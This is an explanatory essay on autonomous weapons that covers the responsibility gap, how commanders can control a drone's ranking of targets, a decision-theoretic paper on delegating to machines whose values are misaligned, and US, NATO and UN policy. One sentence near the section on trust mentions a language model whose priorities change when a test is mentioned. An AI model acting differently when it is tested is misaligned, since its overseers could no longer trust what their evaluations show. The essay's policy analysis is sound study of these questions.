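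The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. Blaming the designers would be unfair if they had warned that the system could choose unexpectedly, since the buyer wanted it to act independently. Blaming the commander would be unfair too, because the order didn't determine the choice and the commander couldn't have predicted it. The machine made the choice, but punishing it would be meaningless because it can't suffer. When nobody can fairly be blamed, philosophers call it a responsibility gap. Sparrow held that an army can fight justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that it is wrong to use weapons that create such a gap.

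Sparrow's main example was an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, which is a war crime. Choosing the radar was not a crime, because both targets were lawful and the enemy killed the four soldiers, so a court would have nothing to try. But the families would want an explanation, and the army would need to know whose decisions to correct. Answering for a ranking therefore mostly means giving reasons to a superior or an inquiry, and perhaps losing a command. This requires less than criminal guilt, so it should be easier to find someone who is answerable.

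Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks critics greatly overstate the gap even for war crimes. Heller argues that a weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, so when it kills, the people who determined what it would attack have decided to kill. On this view it doesn't matter whether anyone foresaw the particular attack, because people also programmed how the weapon responds to new situations.

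This shows that somebody chose to attack radars, but not that anybody chose to attack them before launchers, and in the example nobody did.

A better reply starts from what people knew about the gaps in the rules. Someone who sends out a lorry without testing its brakes is to blame if they fail and it crashes, even though they couldn't have predicted where. Similarly, a commander who knows that a ranked list leaves ties open can foresee that a tie will one day leave somebody under fire. A commander who launches the drone without setting a tie-break, or at least asking how the software breaks ties, should answer for the result.

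In the remaining cases, nobody could reasonably have known that the rules had such a gap. These are accidents, which armies also have with human crews, but an accident is harder to excuse when identical software has already caused a similar one.

A harder problem is that many people contribute to a ranking. The trainers chose the length of the exercises, the testers checked that the drone could recognise a radar, and the commander relied on both. Each acted fairly reasonably and can blame the others. An army could name one officer in advance to answer for the ranking, much as Arkin's responsibility advisor requires the operator to type their name before launch. But Enemark points out that blame has to be fair. Blaming someone who couldn't have understood the machine's choice or intervened in it makes that person a scapegoat and leaves the real cause in place. The officer who signs for a ranking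 therefore needs to have seen how the drone settles the likely conflicts between objectives, and had the power to change it.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) later accepted that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in some restricted settings, but still defended the intuition that something is wrong with letting them choose. Restricting the setting also makes blame easier to assign, because a commander can foresee more of a drone's choices if the drone can meet only a few kinds of situation.

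### What a commander can keep in hand

Enemark uses five signs to judge whether human control of a weapon is meaningful. One is that blame can be assigned fairly. The others are that people control the selection of targets and the decision to fire, that they can act in time, that they don't trust the AI too much, and that the weapon's design builds in this control.

Commanders can keep control of a ranking in several ways, and would probably combine them. The table compares how four of them handle the seven cases that a ranked list does not settle, and what happens under each when the drone loses contact.

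| What the commander keeps | Open cases it settles | Cost when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| The ranked list | None of the seven, unless staff add tie-breaks, minimum odds and expiry times | The list goes out of date |
| The weights | Most ties, one target against several, poor odds of a hit, and waiting if the drone has a forecast | The weights go out of date |
| Limits on area, time and target type | Few, but they make most of them rarer | The drone ignores a launcher just outside the limits |
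| A veto | Any of them, if a person notices the problem in time | The drone either can't fire or fires unsupervised |

With weights, the software can even rank a target that isn't on the list, if it can score that target on the commander's objectives. Weights don't help when two headquarters send different ones, or when the drone is out of contact and the reason for a weight no longer applies, as with the cancelled raid.

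Limits on flight time and area still work when a drone loses contact with its operator. The Harpy, for example, has a maximum flight time and can't leave a set area. A short time limit also protects well against outdated priorities. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in any hour that headquarters changes which targets it ranks highest. A drone that flies for six hours without contact has a 47 percent chance of ending its flight with outdated priorities, compared with about 7 percent for one that flies for forty minutes. However, the second drone may have to leave while a launcher is still firing.

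Enemark doesn't think such limits amount to meaningful control, because important circumstances can change even in a short time. The Harpy attacks only radars, but it apparently can't call off an attack by itself if people unexpectedly come near the radar.

A veto is the most flexible method, because the operator may know about the cancelled raid. However, a veto covers only one proposed attack at a time. If the screen shows only the radar, the operator can confirm that it is a lawful target and let the attack go ahead without learning that the drone chose it over a launcher. Designers could fix this by showing the next-best target beside the chosen one, but the operator would then have to choose between them, which takes longer.

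What the drone does when nobody answers also matters. Under what Enemark calls a "green-light" arrangement, the weapon may not fire until a person approves. Other weapons fire unless someone stops them. Suppose the communications link works 60 percent of the time, and the drone attacks the target the commander would want in 95 percent of cases with a person checking and 80 percent without.

| Arrangement | Attacks the right target | Attacks the wrong target | Doesn't fire |
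|---|---|---|---|
| Needs approval | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| Fires unless stopped | 89% | 11% | 0% |

If the only possible mistake is attacking a less important lawful target, it is clearly better not to require approval, because even mistaken attacks usually do some good. If the weapon might also attack a civilian bus by mistake, requiring approval may well be better. The case for requiring approval therefore rests mainly on the risk that the weapon will misidentify a target, and much less on the risk that it will rank lawful targets wrongly.

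Some vetoes exist only as a matter of policy. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Enemark thinks control means less if someone can give it away by flicking a switch. A commander would be most tempted to do so when the enemy was about to jam the link and a platoon was under fire, and would then know very little about what the drone would find.

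### How much trust delegation requires

All these methods leave some choices to the drone, so the commander has to judge when those choices are likely to be good enough. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal way to do this. It takes into account how closely the machine's values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are available to it (its "reach").

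They find that trusting a machine with whatever problem arises requires near-perfect alignment of values and total trust in its beliefs. These conditions are rarely met. But delegating a particular kind of decision can be the best option even if the machine's values are significantly wrong, because its greater accuracy or reach may more than make up for that.

Suppose the commander values a loaded launcher at 10, an empty one at 0 and a radar at 6. The drone has one munition and never misses. Headquarters estimates an even chance that the launcher is loaded, so attacking it is worth 5 on average. A commander who had to decide in advance would therefore order an attack on the radar. The drone can look at the launcher and judge correctly nine times in ten whether it is loaded, but its software scores a radar at 8 instead of 6.

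When the launcher looks loaded, attacking it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the drone, which is more than 8, so it attacks the launcher. When the launcher looks empty, it attacks the radar. By the commander's own values, this is worth:

(0.5 × 9.6) + (0.5 × 5.4) = 7.5

The average result is 9.6 when the launcher is loaded and 5.4 when it is empty. Delegating to the drone therefore beats the commander's 6 on average, even though the drone overvalues radars by a third.

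Suppose the drone finds a radar and a mortar instead, and both the commander and the software value the mortar at 7. The commander would want the mortar destroyed, but the drone attacks the radar. Even if the software valued radars at 6.1, it could wrongly rank a radar above a target worth 6.05. Any difference in values leads to a mistake on some pair of targets. A commander can tolerate the error when sending the drone only where it will probably find launchers and radars, but trusting it with every possible choice means accepting all those mistakes.

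In the first case, the commander could do just as well by ordering the drone to attack the launcher if it looks loaded and the radar if it doesn't. This order uses the drone's sensors but keeps the commander's values. Commanders should give orders like this whenever they can, but they can do so only for facts they have thought of.

Letting a drone choose its target can be justified even when the commander has better information, because the drone may be able to act in time when the commander can't. If a launcher will fire on a platoon in two minutes and headquarters needs five to reply, headquarters can't save the platoon, and a drone with rather poor priorities may still be better than no drone.

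A commander makes delegation specific to a context by limiting the area, time and target type. But a machine that drew up target lists for a whole campaign would face nearly every kind of choice. Herrmann and colleagues' result on universal delegation therefore supports Roff's caution about such machines. Their framework also allows for uncertainty about the machine's values, but the commander still has to estimate how large the mismatch might be. The commander would find this difficult if the machine were a language model whose priorities change when someone mentions a test.

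### What governments require

American policy doesn't specify how much of the choice of targets a person must make. The Department of Defense directive of January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commanders and operators. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt group, such as supervised base defences.

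The directive's main policy rules don't require anyone to approve the order in which a weapon attacks lawful targets. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from what officials approved. Raising the weight on protecting troops from 0.4 to 0.5 would reverse the earlier drone's choice between the launcher and the radar, but probably no one would call the new weight a substantial change.

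The word "appropriate" has no formal definition either. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Allied standards are similar. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility.

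In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. That deadline had passed by the end of September, but no updated text appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum also orders yearly reviews of the directive and calls for military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. This comes close to calling for control over a ranking, but it doesn't settle who should choose the objectives.

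In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would write the human-judgement standard into law and require that people be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their selection of targets, which would help an inquiry find out why a drone chose a radar over another target. These rules were only a committee's draft, and a congressional watchdog found in October that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow even the department's existing guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

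The UN talks have produced no binding standard for human judgement, and the November 2026 agreement to continue them left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The laws of war still apply to each attack, but the talks have not required any state to have a person set or approve a weapon's ranking of targets.
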